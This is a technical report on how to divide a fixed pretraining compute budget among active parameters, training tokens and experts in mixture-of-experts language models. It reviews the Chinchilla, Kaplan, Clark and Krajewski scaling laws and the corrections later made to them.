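# Compute-Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Pretraining: Dividing a Fixed Training Budget Among Model Size, Tokens and Experts

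## What a training budget buys, and how a mixture-of-experts model spends it

Compute-optimal pretraining means choosing a language model's size, and the amount of text to train it on, to get the most accurate predictions from a fixed amount of computation. Developers usually start from the amount of computation because that is what they pay for, and a cluster of chips running for a given number of weeks can perform only so many calculations. A bigger model needs more calculations for every word it trains on, so it gets through less text on the same budget. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) stores many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each word, so its developer must also decide how many to store.

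### Tokens, parameters and loss

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across a very large collection of documents. At each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The reported loss is the average over many positions, in nats. Guessing evenly across a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 14% on the correct token.

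The model is a large set of numbers called parameters. With each batch, training adjusts all of them in the direction that lowers the loss. Each addition or multiplication during training is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The training budget C is the total number of FLOPs in one pretraining run.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer uses an embedding table to turn each token into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and passes that list through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward layer works on each token separately. An unembedding layer at the end converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Nearly all of the model's parameters are entries in the matrices that make up these layers.

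### Where the factor of six comes from

When a list of numbers passes through a matrix, every entry of the matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token for the forward pass, in which the model produces its prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, splits the backward pass into two matrix products per layer. One gives the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's own parameters, which the update uses. The other gives the slope with respect to the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own version of the same calculation. Each costs as much as the forward product, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOPs per parameter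 per token and the total comes to 6:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and most later work on scaling has kept it.

The rule leaves out some computation, including attention's multiplication of tokens by one another, which involves no parameters. The compute this takes grows with the length of text the model handles at once. *How To Scale Your Model* puts it at T/8d of the rest of the model's compute, for a text of T tokens, a model of width d and a feed-forward layer four times as wide as the model. With 2,048 tokens, that is 3% for a model of width 8,192 and 25% for one of width 1,024. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) also notes that attention matters most at small scale. This is a problem because researchers mostly train small models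 when they fit their formulas.

Looking up a row in an embedding table takes no multiplication, and Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of N. The 2022 Chinchilla study, whose formula most later work builds on, counted every parameter. N therefore stands for different quantities in the two studies, as Pearce and Song (2024) point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*.

For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the rule leaves the developer one free choice, because picking the parameter count N also fixes the token count D. With a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 167 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on 16.7 billion. The best model size lies between one too small to make full use of its data and one too large for the data it gets. The Chinchilla study found that, as the budget rises, model size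 and data should grow at about the same rate.

### One mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

An MoE keeps the attention layers and replaces some or all of the feed-forward layers with a set of E experts, each a small feed-forward network. For each token, the layer does the following.

1. A router, which is a matrix with one row per expert, multiplies the token's list of d numbers and produces E scores.
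2. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
3. Those K experts each process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its score after rescaling the K scores to sum to 1.

Suppose four experts have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and K is 2. The first two experts run, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The other two do no arithmetic for this token and learn nothing from it.

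*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports that routers, if uncorrected, tend to send most tokens to a handful of experts, so only those experts improve and the others take up memory without improving the model. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of a balancing term to the prediction loss. For each expert, the fraction of tokens it received is multiplied by the average probability the router assigned to it, and the term is the sum of these products times E, the number of experts. With four experts, the term equals 1 if routing is perfectly even and 4 if every token goes to one expert with certainty. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), which provides the main fitted formula for MoE budgets, uses a multiple of 0.01.

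If the balancing loss is weighted too heavily, the model gets good at spreading tokens across experts at the expense of predicting them. A newer method adds a small bias to each expert's score, and after every training step raises it for underused experts and lowers it for crowded ones. The bias affects which experts run but not how their outputs are weighted. Reports differ on whether the bias is enough by itself. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that introduced the method, got worse models without the balancing loss. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained stably with no balancing loss across the batch after modifying the bias rule and adding some randomness to the selection, though they kept a weaker balancing term within each sequence.

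A router that balances tokens well on average will still overload some expert in some batch. Many implementations give each expert a fixed capacity, commonly twice its even share, and let tokens beyond that limit skip the layer. At twice the even share, at least half of the total capacity goes unused. Dropless routing uses more flexible matrix code to avoid dropping tokens.

### What sets the cost and what sets the memory

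An MoE has two parameter counts. The active count, N_act, includes attention, embeddings, and the K experts that run for a given token. The total count, N_tot, includes every expert. The FLOPs rule for an MoE uses the active count, C = 6 × N_act × D, because idle experts do no arithmetic. Memory depends on N_tot, because the chips have to hold all the experts when the next token may be routed to any of them.

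Ludziejewski and colleagues give formulas that make the gap concrete. In their models an expert consists of three matrices, each d by 3d, which makes 9d² parameters. Attention takes four d-by-d matrices, or 4d². One expert runs per token, so a block has 13d² active parameters and (4 + 9E)d² in total. The embedding and unembedding tables add 2 × d × 50,257 to both. For a model of width 1,024 with 16 blocks and 32 experts per layer:

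- 16 × 1,024² is 16.8 million, and the two tables hold 103 million.
- N_act = 103 million + 13 × 16.8 million = 321 million.
- N_tot = 103 million + (4 + 9 × 32) × 16.8 million = 5.0 billion.

Each training token takes 6 × 321 million, or about 1.9 billion, FLOPs. The longest run of this model covered 16 billion tokens, for a budget of 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A dense model of 5.0 billion parameters would have needed nearly sixteen times as many FLOPs on the same text. At two bytes per parameter, however, the MoE takes up 10 gigabytes, the same as that dense model, while a dense model that uses as many FLOPs per token as the MoE takes up 0.6 gigabytes.

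A less obvious drawback is that each expert learns from only a fraction of the training tokens. With even routing, each expert in this model receives one token in 32, or 500 million of the 16 billion tokens that the attention layers learn from.

The active parameter count here also depends on whether it includes the two embedding tables. Without them it drops by about a third, from 321 million to 218 million, so the number of tokens per active parameter rises by almost half. In the largest dense model in the same study, which has 2.7 billion parameters, the tables make up only 9% of the total.

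Routing adds very little computation in this example. The router has 32,768 entries per block, against 13.6 million active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) counts 14 FLOPs per router entry instead of 6, but even at that rate routing adds only about half a percent to the block's computation. The share grows when the experts are much smaller and more numerous. At the same width, a layer with 1,024 small experts has a router of about a million entries per block, which at 14 FLOPs each adds roughly a fifth to the block's computation. The budget formula then needs a separate routing term, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) includes one.

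Large models have an even higher ratio of total to active parameters. The model card for *Kimi K3*, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, with 16 of 896 experts running per token.

### Sparsity and granularity

Sarkar and colleagues define sparsity S as the share of parameters that stay idle on a given token, 1 − N_act/N_tot. It is 0.936 for the worked model and 0.963 for Kimi K3. Abnar and colleagues count experts instead, as 1 − K/E, which gives 0.969 for the worked model, and they warn against substituting one measure for the other. Multiplying the worked model's 5.0 billion parameters by 1 − 0.969 gives 156 million active parameters, less than half of the true 321 million, because attention and embeddings are never idle. A developer who used that figure would plan for twice as many tokens as the budget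 allows.

Granularity G is the width of the ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At G = 1, each expert is as wide as the layer it replaces. At G = 2, experts are half as wide and the layer runs twice as many of them, so the number of active parameters stays the same. Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from. A router picking 1 of 32 full-width experts has 32 options for each token, whereas one picking 2 of 64 half-width experts has 2,016.

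Researchers have defined both quantities in several ways, sometimes using the same letter. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure expert width against twice the model width, while Krajewski and colleagues effectively use four times, so the same G means an expert half as wide under Tian, Chen and colleagues' definition. Li and colleagues invert the ratio. The table applies these definitions to a model from *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) with 998 million active and 8.5 billion total parameters, and 4 of 64 experts running per token. Each expert is a quarter of the width of the dense layer, taken here as four times the model width.

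| Source | Name of the quantity | Definition | Value for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Sparsity S | 1 − N_act/N_tot | 0.88 |
| Abnar and colleagues | Sparsity S | 1 − K/E | 0.94 |
| Li and colleagues | Activation sparsity s | total over active feed-forward parameters | 16 |
| Tian and colleagues | Activation ratio A | active experts over all experts | 0.0625 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Granularity G | dense width over expert width | 4 |
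| Tian and colleagues | Granularity G | twice the model width over expert width | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | Granularity g | expert width over dense width | 1/4 |

Other symbols also differ between papers. In Krajewski and colleagues' formulas, E is the expansion rate, the ratio of total to active expert parameters, so this model, with its 64 experts, has E = 16. Tian and colleagues use S for the fraction of active experts that are shared, meaning they run on every token regardless of the router. They also define the training budget as the FLOPs of the forward pass times the number of tokens, excluding embeddings. Taken literally, this definition gives about a third of 6 × N_act × D for the same run, so a budget of 10²² FLOPs in their paper corresponds to roughly 3 × 10²² elsewhere.

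### The allocation problem

With these pieces a developer's decision becomes an optimisation problem. Ludziejewski and colleagues state it as follows, except that they call the budget F where the formula here has C:

minimise L(N_act, D, E) over N_act, D and E, subject to 6 × N_act × D = C

L is a scaling law, a formula that predicts the final loss, with constants fitted to many training runs. Because D must equal C/(6 × N_act), only two free choices remain, the active size N_act and the number of experts E. One way to find the best pair is to fix E, plot the predicted loss against N_act along the budget line (an isoFLOP curve), and find the lowest point. Repeating this for every E and comparing the lowest points gives the compute-optimal configuration, the one with the lowest predicted loss among all those that use budget C.

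Other researchers ask the same question with different variables. Abnar and colleagues search over total parameters and sparsity. Krajewski and colleagues fix the expansion rate at 64 and search over size, tokens and granularity. Sarkar and colleagues search over total parameters, sparsity, granularity and tokens, and replace the FLOPs budget with the computation a real cluster can deliver, given the time its chips spend passing data to one another.

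The number of experts does not appear in the constraint, so a FLOPs budget does not limit it. The width-1,024 model above comes in versions with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 experts. Their total parameters range from 321 million to 5.0 billion, but all six use 1.9 billion FLOPs per token. Any reason to stop adding experts must come from the loss formula or from a second constraint, such as a cap on N_tot set by chip memory.

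## How a budget is split between parameters and tokens in a dense model

The laws that cover experts extend an older one for dense models, which predicts the loss from the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D alone. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed it. Theirs is the Chinchilla study, and the law is:

L = c + a/N^α + b/D^β

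The constant c estimates the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The model term, a/N^α, is the extra loss that arises because a model with N parameters cannot reproduce the ideal predictor, however long it trains. The data term, b/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of updates on a limited sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues write E, A and B for c, a and b.

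Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to the final losses of many training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the original values to c = 1.8172, a = 482.01, α = 0.3478, b = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, a 29-billion-parameter model trained on 566 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.110 + 0.105 = 2.032 nats. Doubling N cuts the model term by 21%, and doubling D cuts the data term by 22%.

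### Solving for the best split

Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = c + a/N^α + b × (6N/C)^β

As N grows the model term falls and the data term rises, so the loss has a minimum somewhere in between. The minimum lies where the slope is zero:

dL/dN = −αa/N^(α+1) + βb × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N, and writing D for C/(6N) again, gives a simple condition:

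αa/N^α = βb/D^β

On a fixed budget, a model 1% larger trains on 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, what the extra parameters gain is exactly what the missing tokens cost. The constant c dropped out when we took the slope, so a developer does not need to know the irreducible loss to choose a size. Solving the condition for N and then for D gives:

N = (αa/βb)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (βb/αa)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

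Dividing the second line by the first gives the number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (βb/αa)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α equals β, the last exponent is zero and the ratio is the same at every budget. Otherwise the ratio changes as the budget grows, and even a small gap between α and β can matter because budgets are so large. With the corrected constants, the exponent is −0.025, and the best ratio falls from 24 tokens per parameter at 10¹⁹ FLOPs to 19 at 10²³ and 16 at 10²⁶. Many researchers treat the ratio as constant. For instance, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) treats α and β as equal within statistical error and assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

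The rule of 20 tokens per parameter makes the calculation short. Setting D = 20N in the budget formula gives C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For a budget of 10²³ FLOPs:

- N = √(10²³/120) = 2.9 × 10¹⁰, or 29 billion parameters.
- D = 20N = 5.8 × 10¹¹, or 580 billion tokens.

The full formula gives 29.4 billion parameters and 566 billion tokens, nearly the same as the shortcut. Since N grows with the square root of C, a developer with four times the budget should double both the parameters and the training tokens.

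### From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla

The first influential advice was very different. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the budget would train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". At their recommended batch size, their fitted formula splits a budget of 10²³ FLOPs into about 135 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, or roughly one token per parameter.

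Developers designed their models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

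1. They trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, trained a range of sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to each isoFLOP curve to find its lowest point.
3. They fitted the five-constant law to all the final losses.

The best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 under the three methods, respectively. These exponents are close, but at Gopher's budget the first method gave a model of 67 billion parameters and the fitted law gave 40 billion.

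DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla on the same budget as Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. On the BIG-bench collection of tasks, it scored 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%.

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher does not isolate the effect of the split. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that turns each batch into parameter changes) and stored its parameters at higher precision, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that this setup also beat Gopher's on a model of 680 million parameters. In a smaller, cleaner test, they trained two models with the same settings and 10²¹ FLOPs each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's recommendation, and the other had 2.80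 billion, close to their own. The smaller model performed better. According to the corrected law, a run with the best split would have reached Gopher's loss with about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, half of what Gopher used.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and took the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. A model stopped early on such a schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule fits its length, so their losses for short runs were too high.

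Later experiments did not support this as the main cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs. They first copied the main features of Kaplan's setup and found that the best size grew as C^0.84 on their main dataset, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size. Then they changed one thing after another:

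- **Counting the last layer.** Kaplan's compute estimate omitted the unembedding layer. Including it brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- **Shortening the warmup.** Training normally starts with a period in which the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the entire best run at the smallest budgets. Matching it to model size brought the exponent to 0.60.
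- **Matching the schedule to the run.** This was Hoffmann's explanation, and it moved the exponent only to 0.57.
- **Tuning the optimiser for each model size.** With a constant learning rate and no decay at all, the exponent fell to 0.50.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the disagreement between the two laws to Kaplan's exclusion of the embedding tables, which take up most of a small model and very little of a large one. By Pearce and Song's fit to Chinchilla's model sizes, going from 1 million to 1 billion parameters outside the tables multiplies the total by only about 180, so growth looks much faster if the tables are ignored. Pearce and Song rewrote Chinchilla's law in Kaplan's units and simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with Chinchilla's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, compared with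 Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the tables.

The two explanations overlap, since both include the uncounted last layer. They differ over warmup, which Pearce and Song did not examine. Porian and colleagues note that these distortions all fade as models grow, because the tables become negligible and a fixed warmup eventually becomes a reasonable length. Kaplan's formula therefore went wrong because distortions in small runs tilted the line that developers then extended to models a hundred times larger. Porian and colleagues' largest model had 901 million parameters, so their agreement with Chinchilla also rests on fairly small models.

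### Errors in the published coefficients

The Chinchilla paper's fitted law disagrees with the paper's advice. The law's constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, while the paper's other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues worked out why. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts. They excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and refitted the law to the other 240.

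Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. The paper printed β as 0.28 where the fit had given 0.2849, and at 10¹¹ tokens that rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. The more serious fault was that the fitting program stopped too soon. It was set to stop when further changes to the constants made little difference to the total error, but Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over their runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement look tiny. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the paper's suspiciously narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on C. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

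The errors in the original constants make little difference within the range of the experiments. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the original fit, before rounding, gives 23 tokens per parameter and the corrected fit gives 24. At larger budgets, the original fit gives 51 at 10²³ FLOPs and 93 at 10²⁶, while the corrected fit gives 19 and 16. The original ratio rises with budget because the original α exceeds β by 0.054.

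The corrected fit is still uncertain. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with the data.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found a different problem, in the parameter counts. The Chinchilla paper lists dimensions and parameter counts for 50 models, and every listed count is larger than a standard formula gives for those dimensions. The gap averages 7.4% and reaches 15.2%. They refitted the scaling law with the listed counts, with the standard formula, and with a modified formula that matches 44 of the 50. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

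They then deliberately distorted the model sizes to test the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the ratio of tokens to parameters but left it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio vary with the budget. As that number went from −40 million to +40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at 0.366, the best model size would grow as C^0.65 at −40 million and as C^0.43 at +40 million. Leaving embedding tables out of the parameter count is a distortion of this second type, and subtracting parameters moves the exponent towards Kaplan's.

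### What a wrong split costs

The loss barely changes near the best model size. The table follows one isoFLOP curve, for a budget of 10²³ FLOPs, using the corrected constants. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the waste in the last column as the difference between this budget and the smaller one that would reach the same loss with the best split.

| Size relative to the best | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Budget wasted |
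|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 7.4 billion | 2.26 trillion | 308 | 2.059 | 48% |
| 1/2 | 14.7 billion | 1.13 trillion | 77 | 2.039 | 16% |
| 1 | 29.4 billion | 566 billion | 19 | 2.032 | 0% |
| 2 | 58.9 billion | 283 billion | 4.8 | 2.039 | 16% |
| 4 | 118 billion | 142 billion | 1.2 | 2.059 | 49% |

A model twice the best size has a loss only 0.007 nats higher, a third of one percent. A model of the best size could still reach that same loss with 16% less compute. At the best split, the loss above the floor c falls as C^−0.178, so removing 3% of it takes about 19% more compute. The percentages in the last column hold at any budget, since they depend only on α, β and how far the size is from the best one. Halving the model at a fixed budget quadruples the tokens per parameter, so when that ratio is off by a factor of four, the size is off by only a factor of two.

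Kaplan's formula is just as flat near its minimum. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. They disagreed with Chinchilla about where the minimum lies, and a mistake about its location wastes more compute. If the corrected law is right, Kaplan's split would waste 55% of a 10²³ FLOP budget, while the original Chinchilla constants would waste 8% before rounding and 16% after. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, a developer who plans for 16 tokens per parameter would waste roughly 16% of the budget if the true best ratio were 4, and 7% if it were 40.

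The flatness also makes the minimum hard to find. On a model of 3 million parameters, Kaplan and colleagues saw the final loss vary by about 0.05 nats between runs, several times the increase in loss from missing the best size by a factor of two. With that much noise, comparing a few runs would not reveal the best size, so researchers fit a curve through many.

The estimated optimum also depends on which curve is fitted. Czech and colleagues examined the parabola method, which Meta used for its Llama 3 models. An isoFLOP curve is slightly lopsided unless α equals β, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola misses the true minimum even with perfect data. For Chinchilla's constants this error is small, at most about 5% in the token count. The error is larger when the model sizes in the experiment are not centred on the best size, which is unknown in advance.

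Both methods were fitted to Llama 3 data points recovered from a published chart. For the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the parabolas recommended about 60% more tokens than the direct fit of the five-constant law. Following that recommendation would waste 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million at $2 per H100-hour (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). On Chinchilla's own isoFLOP data, the parabolas' recommendation for a budget of Chinchilla's size would waste 37.9% of it. Filtering out poorly centred and nearly flat curves reduced the waste only to 12.5%.

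## Why experts looked less useful at scale until training length was allowed to vary

A scaling law for dense models needs two inputs, model size and training tokens, and a law for MoEs also needs at least the number of experts. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study to fit a law for MoEs, but it left tokens out and trained nearly every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Its law implied that experts help less as a model grows and stop helping beyond some size. Two years later, Krajewski and colleagues let the number of tokens vary and concluded the opposite, that experts save more compute as the budget rises.

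### A law fitted at one training length

Clark and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, started from dense models of six sizes, between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In each they replaced every other feed-forward layer with a set of 2, 4, 8 or more experts, doubling up to 512, and ran one expert per token. Repeating this for three routing methods gave 162 MoEs, and the six dense models brought the total to 168. The routing methods were:

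- S-BASE, a learned router like the one described earlier, with an extra step that reassigns tokens within each batch so that every expert receives about the same number.
- RL-R, which trains the router by reinforcement learning and rewards it for choices that lead to better-than-expected predictions.
- HASH, which learns nothing. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by E and takes the remainder as the expert's number, so the same token always goes to the same expert.

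One formula fitted all three methods, with different constants for each:

log L = p log N_act + q log Ê + r log N_act × log Ê + s

The logarithms are to base 10, and Ê is an adjusted count of experts, explained below. Clark and colleagues call the constants a, b, c and d, but this report uses p, q, r and s because a, b and c already have a meaning in the Chinchilla law. For S-BASE, the best of the three methods, p = −0.082, q = −0.108, r = 0.009 and s = 1.104.

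Without the third term, the formula would be a pair of independent power laws. Doubling the model's size would cut the loss by a fixed percentage, and so would doubling the number of experts, whatever the model's size. Clark and colleagues first tried that version, which mispredicted some losses by more than 0.2 nats, mostly because it underestimated the loss of large models with many experts. Adding the third term, the product of the two logarithms, reduced the error on held-out models by 25% to 37%, depending on the routing method. The resulting formula is bilinear, meaning that log L is linear in either logarithm when the other is held fixed.

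### The saturating transform

The straight line in log E does not quite hold at either end of the range. With very few experts, the overhead of routing eats into the benefit, and with hundreds of experts, the returns fall off faster than a power law allows. Clark and colleagues therefore replaced E with Ê:

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)⁻¹) + 1/E_max

At E = 1 the formula gives Ê = E_start, and as E grows without limit Ê approaches E_max. Both are fitted constants. For S-BASE, E_start is 1.85 and E_max is 314, which gives these values:

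| Experts E | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted count Ê | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 54 | 91 | 195 |

Ê stays close to E in the middle of the range. Going from 128 to 512 experts quadruples the memory the experts need but only doubles Ê. For this reason, Clark and colleagues advised using 64 or 128 experts.

The transform improved the fit by only 2 to 7%, but it was kept because it puts a ceiling on Ê. Without that ceiling, the fitted law would imply that a small model with enough experts could match a dense model of any size.

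### The size at which experts would stop helping

The slope of log L with respect to log Ê, q + r log N_act, measures how much experts help at a given model size. Since q is negative and r is positive, the slope is negative for small models, so adding experts lowers the loss, but it moves towards zero as the model grows.

The measurements themselves show the shrinkage. Clark and colleagues also fitted a separate slope for each size, and the table gives those slopes for S-BASE as the percentage by which each doubling of experts lowered the loss. The middle column is 130 billion tokens divided by the number of active parameters.

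| Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Fall in loss per doubling of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 8,700 | 2.4% |
| 25 million | 5,200 | 2.1% |
| 130 million | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 370 million | 350 | 1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 100 | 1.3% |

If the line continues, the slope reaches zero where log N_act = −q/r. Clark and colleagues put that point at 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH. Beyond it, a dense model would be at least as good as any MoE with the same FLOPs per token. The law also implies that adding experts to a model below the cutoff can never make it better than a dense model of the cutoff size.

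The cutoff is very sensitive to the constants because it is found by extending a nearly flat line until it reaches zero. The constants printed to three decimal places give cutoffs of 1 trillion, 32 billion and 220 billion for the three methods, so rounding alone moves two of the three by a factor of more than two. Clark and colleagues noted that a change of 0.01 in RL-R's q would lower its cutoff to 9 billion. To check, they trained a much larger RL-R model, with 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts, and it still outperformed its dense counterpart by a wide margin.

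The form of the law also guarantees a cutoff, because a straight line in log N_act must cross zero somewhere whenever r is positive. The measured gain shrank by nearly half over a ninetyfold increase in size. The measurements do not show whether it eventually vanishes or levels off, and the cutoff for S-BASE is at 700 times the size of the largest model in the sweep.

### What the fixed token count leaves out

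For someone dividing up a budget, a more basic problem is that the law does not include D. Every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, so training a model takes 6 × 130 billion × N_act FLOPs, and the budget determines the model's size. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the law covers only models with 1.3 billion active parameters. It can predict the effect of adding experts to such a model, but not the effect of shrinking the model and training it on more text.

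Because the token count stayed the same, larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. In the table above, the largest models gained least from experts, but we cannot tell from the fit whether the decline came from their size or from having fewer tokens per parameter.

None of the models in the sweep was short of data. The largest saw 100 tokens per parameter, five times Chinchilla's ratio. The shortage appears when the line is extended. A model of 937 billion active parameters trained on 130 billion tokens would see one token for every seven parameters. The corrected Chinchilla constants give a rough idea of what that means, although they come from different data and from dense models:

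| Active parameters, all with 130 billion tokens | Model term | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1.54 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 937 billion | 0.03 | 0.18 |

If experts help mainly by making a model behave like a larger one, they mostly reduce the model-size term of the loss, which is already small at 937 billion parameters. A training run at that size would take 7.3 × 10²³ FLOPs. For the same compute, the corrected dense law recommends about 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, so the model at the cutoff is far too large for that budget.

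Clark and colleagues acknowledged that their values hold only at 130 billion tokens and expected the cutoff to rise with more. In Appendix F, they argued that it makes little sense to speak of a language model's converged performance on such large datasets, since even their smallest model was still improving when its run ended. To test this, they retrained the 15-million-parameter model with 1, 64, 128 and 512 experts, using only HASH routing, at about a third of the usual training length and at four times the usual length. Four times as many tokens lowered the loss by 0.05 nats without experts and by 0.07 nats with 512, so the model with experts gained more. The difference of 0.02 is no bigger than the threshold they used elsewhere for treating a result as real, so the evidence is weak, though it is consistent with later work.

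The same appendix reports that models compared at the same token count gave different slopes for the effect of experts, depending on how far each had progressed through its learning rate schedule. Clark and colleagues left modelling these effects to others, but maintained that their analysis would hold at other training lengths, even if its numbers changed.

Hoffmann and colleagues raised the fixed-token objection the same year in the Chinchilla paper, writing that the fixed count was "potentially underestimating the improvements of branching", by which they meant routing. Several people, including Hoffmann and Clark, co-wrote both papers.

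### Letting the token count vary

Krajewski and colleagues addressed the objection with over 100 training runs. Their MoEs had between 129 million and 3.7 billion total parameters and trained on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. They fixed the expansion rate, the ratio of total to active expert parameters, at 64, following Clark and colleagues' advice, and varied the granularity G from 1 to 16. For comparison, they also trained dense models with 3 million to 85 million parameters.

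The MoEs differed from Clark and colleagues' models in more than training length. Experts replaced every feed-forward layer instead of every other one. Each expert also chose its tokens from a group of 256, instead of each token choosing its experts, so the load was balanced by construction.

Their law extends the Chinchilla formula:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N_tot^α + b/D^β

N_tot counts all parameters outside the embedding tables, including those of idle experts. Krajewski and colleagues included granularity only in the model term because longer training lowered the loss by nearly the same amount at every granularity they tried. They kept the constant a because without it a model with infinitely small experts would reach the irreducible loss c, however few parameters it had. For the dense models they fitted the plain Chinchilla form with the same c.

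| Constant | What it sets | MoE | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | the loss floor | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| a | the size of the model term | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| α | how fast the model term falls as parameters grow | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| b | the size of the data term | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β | how fast the data term falls as tokens grow | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| g | the extra model term at G = 1 | 2.1 | – |
| γ | how fast that extra falls as experts get smaller | 0.58 | – |

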